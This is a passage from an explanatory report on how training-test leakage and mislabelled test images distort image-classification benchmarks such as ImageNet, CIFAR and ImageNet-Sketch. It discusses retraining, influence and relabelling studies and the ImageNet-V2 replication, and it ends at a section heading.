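Researchers can measure how a leak affects a score by training the same model with and without the leaked images, then testing both versions on the same pictures. On ImageNet, removing exact copies of validation images hardly changed overall accuracy. But an image-text model lost more than half of its accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar images when all such images were removed from its training data.

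### What retraining adds and what it costs

Retraining keeps the test images the same, so any difference in difficulty between leaked and unleaked images cancels out:

effect of the leak = (accuracy on the leaked images after training with the copies) − (accuracy on the same images after training without them)

Multiplying this by the leaked share of the test set gives the effect on the overall score.

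Testing a model that never trained on the leaked images takes less computation than retraining, but two such models can give conflicting results. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) tried this on brain scans with two image-text models. One scored 3.5 points higher on the leaked scans than on the rest, and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the test could not show whether the leaked scans were easier or harder.

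Retraining takes a lot of computation, even for small models. Each run in *FineVision* took about 20 hours on 32 graphics processors for a 460-million-parameter model. Detecting small effects also takes many runs, because the same network trained twice on the same data gets slightly different scores. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) trained one network 100 times on CIFAR-100, and the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points. With that much variation, detecting a 0.2-point effect with reasonable confidence takes about 16 runs of each version.

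### ImageNet without the copied images

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) removed the 831 training copies of Kisel and colleagues' 797 validation images and retrained two models. One was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The other was ViT-3B, a vision transformer with about three billion parameters, pretrained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

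| Model and training set | All validation images | Leaked images | Leaked images, any valid label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with copies | 76.0% | 26.9% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, without copies | 76.0% | 40.2% | 82.1% |
| ViT-3B, with copies | 89.5% | 42.5% | 93.4% |
| ViT-3B, without copies | 89.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, even though every removed image had a label that conflicted with the test label. ResNet-50's gain of 13.3 points on the leaked images amounts to about 106 more correct answers, or 0.2 points on the full validation set. Chance differences between training runs could easily hide a change of that size.

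Vasudevan and colleagues offer another reason the removal did not help. Experts had already listed all the valid labels for 320 of the leaked images, which have 331 copies in the training set. The training label was on the list for 219 of those copies (66%). Most of the copies therefore trained the models to give a correct answer that ImageNet's usual scoring counts as a mistake.

The experiment also tests Ramos and colleagues' view that memorised training labels caused ResNet-50's low accuracy on identical copies. If memorisation were the whole cause, the retrained network should have scored about 77% on these images, as it did on the others, but it scored only 40.2%. Memorisation of the exact copies explains about a quarter of ResNet-50's shortfall and only about a twentieth of ViT-3B's. Most of the rest seems to come from images that fit several labels, since both models did well on them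 when any valid label counted as correct.

The true share due to memorisation may be somewhat higher, because Vasudevan and colleagues removed only exact copies, though they also found many near-duplicates in the training set. For one validation image of two dogs playing, the ten most similar training images all showed the same two dogs, each with one of two labels. A retrained model could still learn a conflicting label from such images.

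Kisel and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2's score rose by 0.95 points when they dropped the 797 leaked images from the test. If memorisation lowered the model's accuracy on those images by 13 points, as it did ResNet-50's, it accounts for only about 0.2 points of the rise, and the rest comes from no longer testing on ambiguous images. The same loss would, however, explain most of the 17 points by which EfficientNetV2 trails OpenCLIP on the leaked images.

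### CLIP without images similar to the tests

CLIP and similar image-text models do much better than ImageNet-trained classifiers on unusual test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes. One possible reason is that their web-scale training data already contains those sketches or very similar ones. A model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those that had no similar image there, though the duplicated sketches may simply be easier to classify.

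Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, therefore retrained CLIP on filtered data:

1. They removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which halved its size with little loss of accuracy. Training still took several days per model on eight graphics processors.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measured by CLIP's features.
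3. They removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that. The filtered LAION was then no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

The main version of the experiment trained CLIP on LAION plus ImageNet's training images. Filtering against ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Filtering against ImageNet's validation set removed only 377,340 images and changed accuracy on that set by 0.04 points.

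A second version left out the ImageNet images and filtered LAION against six test sets at once. The table compares this version with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects.

| Model | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unfiltered | 62.1% | 48.6% | 72.6% |
| CLIP, filtered | 61.5% | 42.0% | 67.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.2% | 27.6% | 39.8% |

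Filtering cut CLIP's lead on sketches from 21 points to 14 but did not reverse the ranking on any of these test sets. The comparison favours CLIP even more at equal ImageNet accuracy. The sketch-filtered CLIP scored 68% on the ImageNet validation set in the main version. An ImageNet-trained model with the same validation score would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches.

The filter also removed far more than leaked images, so these losses overstate the effect of leakage. Only about 3% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION. Even if CLIP had misclassified all of those after filtering, its accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points, not 5.4. The rest of the loss must come from removing images that merely resembled the test images.

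One objection is that images similar to ImageNet's tests might be better training images in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in a related experiment, where they removed much larger numbers of similar images. Accuracy fell on the ImageNet-based tests but in several cases rose on two digit-recognition tests, so the removed images were not better for every task.

### CLIP without sketches and paintings

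The filtered data still contained many other sketches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats, from which CLIP could learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier filtered set were *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. The lower estimate for ImageNet's training set was 0.4%.

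The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers so that 98% of the images assigned to each group belonged there, and left out the uncertain images. This left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on several mixtures of the two, all of equal size, and averaged its accuracy over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, after removing images of the wrong kind from each.

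| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The photographs-only set lacks both the renditions and the uncertain images, so the first two rows alone do not show which absence lowered CLIP's accuracy. The third row shows that it was the missing renditions, because swapping 13 million photographs for renditions restored the lost accuracy without bringing back any uncertain images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that a larger set of photographs would fix the problem.

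CLIP trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on unusual photographs, but its robustness on renditions fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. The two CLIP studies are compatible, because the first removed close matches to the test images and the second removed their whole style. Training on other sketches is not leakage, and a developer who needs a model for sketches has good reason to prefer ordinary CLIP. But its lead over an ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence that it generalizes better to styles it has never seen, because much of that test is in-distribution for CLIP.

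### Estimates from thousands of models

Retraining without a group of images measures their combined effect. Feldman and Zhang wanted to measure the *influence* of each training image on each test image:

influence of i on j = P(correct on j when i is in the training set) − P(correct on j when i is left out)

Training separate models without each image would take millions of runs. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training set. Each training image was therefore used by about 70% of the networks, and comparing those networks with the rest gave an estimate of how the image affected accuracy on each test image. With 4,000 networks, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 1.7 percentage points.

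Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which including the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They considered only training images that the networks had to memorise, meaning that the networks classified them much less accurately when they were left out of training. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, covering 8.9% of the test images, and 1,641 in ImageNet, covering 2.9%. Most of these test images depended strongly on only one training image.

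Retraining confirmed the estimates on CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered average accuracy over 100 runs from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. A general shortage of training data would have spread the loss across more of the test set.

Only part of this loss is due to leakage. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the pairs had less influence than that. Those usually showed similar objects from different sources, and a classifier is supposed to learn from rare examples like these. The high-influence pairs were also similar across four network designs, so leaks within CIFAR-100 probably help these designs on many of the same images, which limits how much the leaks can change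 the ranking.

Influence can miss a leak if the training set contains several copies of the test image. Suppose there are two copies and either is enough for a correct answer. When a network trains on a random 70% of the data, the second copy is present 70% of the time, so adding the first helps only 30% of the time. With a random 10% of the data, adding the first would help 90% of the time.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, varied the size of the random subsets and found an example of this kind: subsets of 10% revealed a group of near-duplicates that subsets of 50% had missed. Their method fits a simple formula, called a *datamodel*, to each test image:

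predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images included

The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A training image with a large positive weight helps the network classify that test image. When chosen groups of CIFAR-10 images were removed, the changes the formula predicted had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual changes. The 50% subsets alone required training 300,000 small networks, about a week of computation on a machine with eight graphics processors.

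To look for leaks, Ilyas and colleagues took the ten training images with the largest weights for each CIFAR-10 test image and showed them to nine paid annotators. For roughly 10% of test images, more than half of the annotators marked the same training image as coming from the same scene. Recht and colleagues found leaks for 8% of test images, and Barz and Denzler for 2.9%. Part of the difference is probably due to the definition, since Ilyas and colleagues count two different shots of one scene as a leak. Their search may also be better, since datamodels found more of the leaks than a search by network features did on satellite photographs, where map coordinates show which images overlap.

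A strong dependence on a few training images does not prove a leak. In a sample of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images made networks misclassify about 20% of them. That is twice the share that annotators marked as leaked, so a person still has to look at the images to confirm a leak.

### Planted leaks and multimodal language models

Researchers can also add test images to the training set on purpose. If they choose the images at random, the leaked and unleaked ones are equally hard on average.

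Feldman and Zhang trained their networks to study memorisation, but the results also serve as a retraining experiment on leakage. Each CIFAR-100 training image was used in 70% of the runs, so it can be treated as a test image that leaked into those runs with its label. The networks scored about 72% on images they had not trained on, while networks of this kind typically fit 95% to 100% of their training images. Leaking a random 1% of the test set with correct labels would therefore add about 0.2 to 0.3 points to the overall score. The benefit is uneven. Training on an image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by more than 25 points for 36% of the training images, but the networks would have classified many of the others correctly anyway.

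*FineVision* trained the same small multimodal language model on four public datasets, including its own, then retrained it after removing suspected leaks, the images that matched a benchmark. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points for the FineVision dataset, where 1.02% of training images had matched, and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the other three, where 2.15% to 3.05% had. The order of the four datasets did not change, because their scores had been at least 3 points apart. However, FineVision's lead over the others grew by 1.1 to 2.1 points, which could have changed the order if the scores had been closer.

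Some of these losses may come from removing legitimate training data rather than memorised test images. The search also flagged false matches, such as charts made from the same template with different numbers, which are legitimate examples of the kind of chart that the benchmark uses. Retraining after removing the same number of unflagged charts and documents would help to separate the two effects.

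## Relabelling studies of existing test sets

Researchers have relabelled all or part of ImageNet's validation set at least six times since 2020. The new labels seldom changed the order of classifiers trained on ImageNet, but they shrank those classifiers' lead over models that learned from captions or text, and put some image-text models ahead. The size of this effect varies widely between sets of new labels.

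### How annotators choose among 1,000 classes

Few people can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so researchers usually relabel a test set in three steps:

1. Trained models propose labels for each image, and the original label joins the list.
2. Annotators look at the image and mark every proposed label that applies.
3. The researchers combine the answers and keep the labels with enough support. An image can end up with several valid labels, one, or none.

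In most of these studies, annotators could not choose a class that no model had proposed. The list of proposals therefore has to be long enough to include the valid labels, but a longer list makes annotation slower and more expensive. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) started with 19 models, which proposed an average of 13 labels per image. They had five experts label 256 images and used the results to look for a smaller group of models. Six models still proposed 97.1% of the labels the experts had accepted, with an average of 7.4 proposals per image.

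Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review if all six models agreed with it, which left 24,889 of the 50,000 images to check. This saved a lot of work, but the models had all trained on ImageNet's labels, so the rule cannot detect an error that all of them had learned to repeat.

Five paid annotators judged each remaining image. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers using a statistical method that estimates how often each annotator is wrong. For animals, which many people cannot tell apart, they counted the original label as a sixth vote.

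The labels annotators accept also depend on how researchers ask the question. Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 images, first asking annotators about each proposed label on its own. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the original. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the likely ones together and had to pick one for each object.

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes, studied the images, and wrote a definition for each class before labelling anything. At first the annotators labelled every object they could find, but the results depended on how hard each of them looked, so the team limited the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing.

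### Scoring with several valid labels

Under *multi-label scoring*, an answer is correct if it matches any of the image's valid labels:

accuracy = (number of images where guess is a valid label) / (number of images with at least one valid label)

If a photograph originally labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, the answer "desk" is then correct. Volkov and colleagues also accept either name when two class names mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

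Tsipras and colleagues found that, under the original scoring, models did more than 10 points worse on images with several objects than on other images. The difference almost disappeared when any object in the image counted as a correct answer.

Top-5 accuracy is even more lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list all five and always be right. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested 72 models and found that the median model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 percentage points above its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below its top-5 accuracy.

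Studies differ in how they treat images with no valid label. Beyer et al. and Volkov et al. left them out. In their 2026 relabelling, Kisel et al. counted every answer on such images as correct. Images with no valid label made up 4.3% of their set, so this rule could raise a model's score by up to 4.3 percentage points. The gain is largest for models that rarely matched the original labels on those images.

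### The relabellings of 2020

Most of the models in the 2020 studies were trained on ImageNet's labels, and relabelling the test images hardly changed their ranking. Shankar and colleagues had three trained people review all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models made on about 40,000 images, roughly half of them from ImageNet's validation set. They found multiple valid labels on 18.2% of the validation images, but the ranking changed little.

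In Beyer and colleagues' results for 29 models, only two pairs changed places. A ResNeXt, a convolutional network first trained on Instagram photographs, moved from 0.11 points behind an improved ResNet-50 to 0.37 points ahead. SimCLR, which learns mostly from unlabelled images, went from 0.46 points ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.12 points behind.

The gaps between the best models shrank under the new labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the later progress on ImageNet therefore consisted of matching the original labels more often without giving more valid answers.

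Beyer and colleagues also scored the original labels as if they were a model's answers. The original labels matched the new ones on 90.0% of images, compared with 90.5% for the two best models. When one of the best models disagreed with the original label and only one of the two answers was valid, it was more often the model's.

Models had not yet reached the highest accuracy possible on the images. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on 1,000 validation images, and the best of them scored 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best network. The people did worst on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 object classes, the best person scored over 99% and the best network scored 95%.

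### Larger models on mislabelled images

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked only the images most likely to be mislabelled, because checking every image is expensive. An algorithm flagged these images by comparing each label with a model's predicted probabilities. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three of them chose only the original label.

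| Test set | Flagged images | Confirmed errors | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged images. Experts who reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images found a problem with 16.0% of them, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate for ImageNet was closer to 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, the problem was a second object that the label didn't cover. If those cases don't count as errors, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

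Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models on the original and the corrected labels. The models' overall ranking stayed essentially the same, but their ranking on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which most workers had agreed on a new label changed drastically.

| Model | Matches original label | Matches corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
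| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

On these 1,428 images, NASNet-large, a large and accurate network, fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. The overall ranking held because the images make up less than 3% of the test set, so ResNet-18's 16-point lead over NASNet on them shifts the difference in overall accuracy by only about 0.5 points.

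The CIFAR-10 results were in the same direction but came from just 18 images. With corrected labels, VGG-11 classified 12 of them correctly and the larger VGG-19 only seven.

Size does not fully explain the result, since AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, came last on the corrected labels. How the images were selected may also have affected the result. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet errors and propose new labels, so the 1,428 images are ones where that network disagreed with the original label and the workers accepted its alternative. Networks whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's would do well on these images even if they had no general advantage on mislabelled ones.

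### The "6% more errors" threshold

Northcutt and colleagues report that ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images in the test set tripled, from 2.9% to about 9%. They describe this as an increase of just 6%, meaning 6 percentage points.

They calculated what would happen if they removed correctly labelled images at random, so that the 1,428 mislabelled ones made up a growing share of the test set. They did not add any errors or retrain any models. Raising that share to 9% would mean removing about 69% of the correctly labelled images. ResNet-50 would still score higher than the other network on the original labels of this smaller test set, because it matches more of the wrong labels.

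By the same calculation, the two networks tie on corrected labels when

(share mislabelled) × (ResNet-18's lead on those images) = (share correctly labelled) × (ResNet-50's lead on the rest)

ResNet-18 leads ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the mislabelled images. For the two to tie at the published threshold, where 9% of images are mislabelled, ResNet-50 would have to lead by only about 0.9 points on the rest. Its usual lead on ImageNet is about 6 points, which would put the tie near 40%. The published threshold therefore looks much too low, and ordinary benchmarks probably have far too few mislabelled images for ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50.

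### Relabelling with newer models

The two relabelling studies of 2026 also tested multimodal language models, which the earlier studies could not. In March, Kisel and colleagues published new labels for 625 of ImageNet's classes, leaving out most wild animals because non-experts find them hard to identify. Under the new labels, EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth among 13 models, behind two versions of the image-text model SigLIP 2. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points, although the rule for images without a valid label may account for part of that.

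In August, Volkov and colleagues extended the work to all 1,000 classes. They found roughly 12% of the original labels wrong, either because a different class was valid (8.3% of images) or because the image showed nothing from any ImageNet class (3.8%). Several labels were valid for 33.3% of the images.

The next table groups their ten models by type. Its last two columns give accuracy on the corrected labels for images with exactly one valid label.

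| Type of model | Gain from corrected labels | Accuracy where the original label was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | 5.1 to 6.1 points | 77% to 81% | 46% |
| Image-text models | 2.3 to 3.0 points | 93% to 94% | 43% to 44% |
| Supervised classifiers | 0.05 to 1.2 points | 94% to 97% | 36% to 37% |

The order of the three types reverses between the last two columns. Multimodal language models did worst where the original label was right and best where it was wrong. All the models had difficulty with the mislabelled images, so these are not just easy pictures that were carelessly labelled.

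### A rank change worked through

On the original labels, the supervised EfficientNetV2 scored 87.07% and SigLIP2 85.82%. On the corrected labels, EfficientNetV2 scored 88.23% and SigLIP2 88.43%. A lead of 1.25 points became a deficit of 0.20. (SigLIP2 here is a smaller version of the SigLIP2-g model that also overtook EfficientNetV2.)

Volkov and colleagues' accuracies for different groups of images show where the final lead comes from.

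| Images | Number | EfficientNetV2's lead in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original label valid | 43,964 | about +180 |
| Original label wrong | 4,150 | about −280 |
| All | 48,114 | about −100 |

EfficientNetV2 is slightly better on the large group but clearly worse on the small one. As the formula for rank changes predicts, much worse performance on a few thousand mislabelled images can outweigh a small advantage on all the others.

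With the original labels, EfficientNetV2 led by about 600 images. The shift of about 700 comes entirely from images whose original label was wrong or incomplete, because the old and new scoring give the same results on the other 28,685 images.

SigLIP2's final lead is small enough that another sample of photographs might reverse it. The change in the gap is larger and more reliable. Kisel and colleagues also found this change, with EfficientNetV2 going from leading the same SigLIP2 model by 1.98 points to trailing it by 0.30. However, the same research group did much of the labelling in the two studies.

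### Learned labelling habits

These results fit the idea that supervised classifiers learn the labelling habits shared by ImageNet's training and validation sets, and lose the advantage this gives them when the labels are corrected. Models trained on captions had less opportunity to learn these habits.

Beyer and colleagues tested whether models had learned such habits. They calculated the score of an imaginary model that recognises everything in an image but chooses among the valid labels at random. For the class "desktop computer", this model would match the original label about 30% of the time, because most of those photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best real models matched the original label 71% of the time, so they had some way of guessing which object ImageNet's makers had searched for.

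Tsipras and colleagues found that models often predicted the original label even when most annotators had named another object as the main one. Models that just named the most prominent object would not do this, although they could also beat random choice if that object was usually the labelled one.

Two versions of DINOv3 in Kisel and colleagues' study come close to a controlled comparison. DINOv3 learns to describe images without class labels, so it needs a further step to classify them. One version used text to match images to class names. The other took a vote among the labels of the 11 most similar images in ImageNet's training set, which was its only use of ImageNet's labels.

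| Version of DINOv3 | Original labels | Corrected labels | Accuracy where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches class names | 81.0% | 85.0% | 36% |
| Votes with ImageNet's training labels | 84.2% | 85.6% | 27% |

The last column again covers only images with one valid label. The version that used ImageNet's labels gained less from the corrections and did worse on the mislabelled images, as the explanation predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the voting version was also a much larger network.

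A stronger test would train the same network twice, once on the original training labels and once on corrected ones. None of these studies did this, and Volkov and colleagues corrected only the validation set. Beyer and colleagues tried something similar by removing training images whose labels a strong model failed to predict. For a ResNet-50, this raised accuracy by 0.9 points on the original validation labels and 0.8 on the new ones. If the removal had stopped the network from learning the systematic errors in the original labels, accuracy should have risen less on those labels than on the new ones. But the strong model had been trained on ImageNet's labels, so it probably predicted the same errors, which left those images in the training set.

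Another possible cause, according to Northcutt and colleagues, is that developers have used the validation set for years to choose network designs and settings, and may have favoured designs that happen to match its errors. This would also raise supervised classifiers' scores on the original labels, even if the training set were corrected.

### Is multi-label scoring too permissive?

Accepting several answers makes a test easier, so a model's score might rise under the new rule without the model being any better. This would matter most for models that often name a secondary object.

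The rule does not explain why SigLIP2 overtook EfficientNetV2, because almost all of SigLIP2's lead comes from images with exactly one valid label, where neither model gets extra chances. On those 31,448 images, SigLIP2 scored 89.11% and EfficientNetV2 scored 88.78%. On images with several valid labels, they scored 87.16% and 87.18% respectively.

Volkov and colleagues also cropped the photographs so that each crop contained only one labelled object. SigLIP2 scored 77.95% on these crops and EfficientNetV2 scored 76.67%. This comparison is less fair because ImageNet classifiers train on whole photographs and may be less accurate on crops.

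EfficientNetV2 scored 87% both on images with two valid labels and on images with six or more, even though more answers count as correct for the second group. Images with many labels tend to be crowded scenes with small objects, which are harder to recognise.

### Suggestions from models

Annotators who see a model's suggestions may accept labels they would not have chosen otherwise. In Volkov and colleagues' study, the annotators saw the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked as most likely. OpenCLIP is an image-text model like SigLIP2, so any influence would tend to favour the models that gained from relabelling. Multimodal language models supplied the suggestions in a later round of checks, which was still under way when the study was published.

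Kisel and colleagues' results show how much model suggestions could influence annotators. Annotators who had rejected an image's original label were asked to reconsider the image. They saw four anonymous suggestions in random order: GPT-4o's answer, SigLIP 2's answer, the original label and their team's earlier label. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the earlier label, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. With the revised labels, GPT-4o's accuracy on the reconsidered images rose from 34% to 55%.

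GPT-4o may have found real mistakes, or the annotators may have been too willing to accept plausible answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no annotators reconsidered the same images without suggestions.

Beyer and colleagues' labels offer a partial check, because the suggestions behind them came from older models trained on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues used these labels to score GPT-5.4 and EVA-02, the best supervised classifier in their study. EVA-02 led by 13.9 points, compared with 13.7 under Volkov and colleagues' own labels. Suggestions from newer models are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the gap narrowed.

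### Disagreement between relabellings

Different teams often label the same image differently. In their 2024 review of earlier relabellings, Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study. The studies agreed completely on only 33% of the validation set. Complete agreement is a strict standard, since one extra object on one team's list counts as a disagreement. But the teams also differed on how many of the original labels were wrong.

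| Relabelling | Images | Original label wrong, another valid | No valid label | Several valid labels | EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 18.3% | 18.1 points |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.9% | 13.9 points |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 10.9 points |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% | 33.3% | 13.7 points |

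On the original labels, EVA-02's lead is about 19.5 points on each of the three sets of images. The four relabellings reduce it by between 1.3 and 8.7 points. The choice of images explains little of this variation, since EVA-02 led by 13.8 and 13.7 points when Volkov and colleagues scored the two smaller sets with their own labels.

Differences between the relabelling methods probably explain most of the spread. Shankar and colleagues reviewed only answers given by models published up to 2018. If GPT-5.4 correctly names something that none of those models named, its answer is still marked wrong, so their labels may make the gap look too large.

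Tsipras and colleagues' labels may understate EVA-02's accuracy. Their annotators had no special training and probably rejected many correct labels for dog breeds and other animals. On the single-object images where they had rejected the original label, EVA-02 matched their new label 16% of the time. Its accuracy on the same images was 77% under Volkov and colleagues' labels.

Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts either, but they consulted a database of photographs identified by experts and sometimes traced an image to its source. Their labels are probably the best available for comparing different types of model. However, the team scored only EVA-02 and the multimodal language models on the older relabellings, so the reversal between EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2 still depends on one research group's labels.

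## New test sets and their own faults

A relabelled test set still contains the old images, which developers have used for years to choose between models, so researchers have also collected new images. On new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, made in the same way as the originals, classifiers scored 3 to 15 points lower but ranked in almost the same order. Much of the ImageNet drop came from noise in the votes that decided which images to include. Other new test sets keep only images that models get wrong, so they tend to collect wrong labels, which have distorted scores more than rankings.

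### Repeating the making of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they chose 2,000 unused pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the same mix of search terms as the original. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals, and Mechanical Turk workers did nearly the same task as the original annotators. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNet-V2.

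Every model scored lower on the new images. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
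| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The order hardly changed. PyramidNet stayed first on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first place to third and NASNet-large rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so chance could explain the swap. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points

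ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A one-point lead on the original CIFAR-10 test set therefore became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one.

### Causes ruled out

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the margin of error is about one point for each new set. Near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 account for at most one point of its drop. Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

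- *Badly tuned settings.* They tried many training settings for a VGG network, and the best raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- *Images that people find harder.* Nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong in each set. They scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones.
- *A visible difference between the sets.* Networks trained to tell new images from old ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
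- *Unfamiliar content.* Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to only 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.

Later models' gains over earlier ones were larger on the new images than on the original ones. This is good evidence against the most worrying explanation for the lower scores, a form of overfitting that would mislead comparisons. If years of choosing models by their test scores had fitted them to the original images, the gains should have shrunk on new ones, because later models have been through more of this selection. However, Recht and colleagues note that test set reuse could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

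### One shift in difficulty, many different drops

Better models lost fewer points, which might suggest that they are more robust. A simple model from the same paper offers another reading. Suppose each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If difficulty follows a bell curve, then

z(accuracy) = (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty)

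Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the new images are harder on average but just as varied, every classifier's z falls by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

The published scores fit this model closely. All seven CIFAR-10 models in Recht and colleagues' main table fell by 0.42 to 0.47 in z, although their accuracy drops ranged from 2.9 to 12.5 points. The eight ImageNet models fell by 0.31 to 0.36 in z. A uniform rise in difficulty would therefore roughly account for the smaller drops of the best CIFAR-10 models, even if they were no more robust than the others. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it does not explain why the new images were harder.

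The choice of images mattered a great deal for ImageNet. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who ticked it as showing the class. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidate images and checked each set by hand for wrong labels.

| How they chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
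| At least 70% of workers ticked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often ticked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first set is ImageNet-V2. Its images had a higher average selection frequency (the share of annotators who judged that an image matched its label) than the original validation images, which averaged 71%. The new images therefore appeared to be slightly clearer than the old ones, which made the drop of nearly 12 points in accuracy puzzling.

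### Noise in the annotators' votes

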